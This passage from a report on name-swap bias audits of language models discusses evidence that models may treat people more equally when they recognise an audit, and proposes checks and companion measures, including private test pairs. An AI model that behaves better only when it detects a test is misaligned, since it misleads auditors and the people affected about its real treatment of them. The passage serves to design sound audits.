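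Models may have given equal shares in the obvious version because they recognised it as an audit, because training on similar tests had taught them to answer equally, or because equal shares are the right answer when people have equal needs. Lukk points out that the last explanation does not account for the larger gaps in the disguised version, but those gaps may be partly noise. Lukk averaged their absolute sizes, so chance differences in either direction raise the average, and varying the requests allows more of these differences.

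Other studies provide weaker support. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that six open-weight models used "they" more and "he" less when a prompt drew attention to gender or looked like a test. But some prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun", which changes the task as well as making the test more obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign that recognising a test explained a change in the gap in hiring ratings. When they let two models reason before answering, the gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but the models recognised the tests about as often as before.

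A model that recognises an audit might show a smaller gap than it does in ordinary use. This is a reasonable concern even when the two versions of a pair arrive in separate queries, although none of the evidence above shows that it happens in that case. An auditor can check by running the same pairs with a sentence that calls the case a fairness test, and again with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the gap is smaller with the first sentence, the model responds to being tested. If the gap is the same, the model may have recognised the test in both runs, so the auditor should also try pairs modelled on the firm's real requests. When audits are repeated, published pairs can end up in a later model's training data, so the auditor should keep some pairs private and compare results on old pairs with results on new ones.

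### Companion measures

The table shows which of these changes a swap audit would detect and what an auditor could add to catch the rest.

| Kind of change | Would a swap audit detect it? | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Names decide more cases, equally in both directions | The flip rate would, but the gap would not | Placebo flip rate, and the gap for each kind of case |
| The model becomes stricter or more lenient with everyone | No | Approval rate and scores on a fixed set of cases with agreed answers |
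| The model penalises something more common in one group, such as a career break | No | Success rates of real applicants, and pairs that differ only in that feature |
| The model penalises any named person | No | A nameless version of each case |
| The model stops judging merit | No, and the gap may seem to improve | Strong applications for the wrong job, and weak ones full of keywords |
| Treatment changes for an untested group or combination of groups | No | More groups, with results for each combination |
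| Bias moves to another outcome | Only if the auditor records that outcome | Amounts, requests for information and refusals, as well as decisions |
| The wording about some people changes | Not if the auditor records only decisions | Share of pairs with large differences in wording, compared with reruns under the same name |
| Internal associations change but decisions do not | No | Comparison of activations with the previous version, as a reason to test further |
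| The model treats people more equally when it recognises a test | No | Private pairs that resemble real requests |
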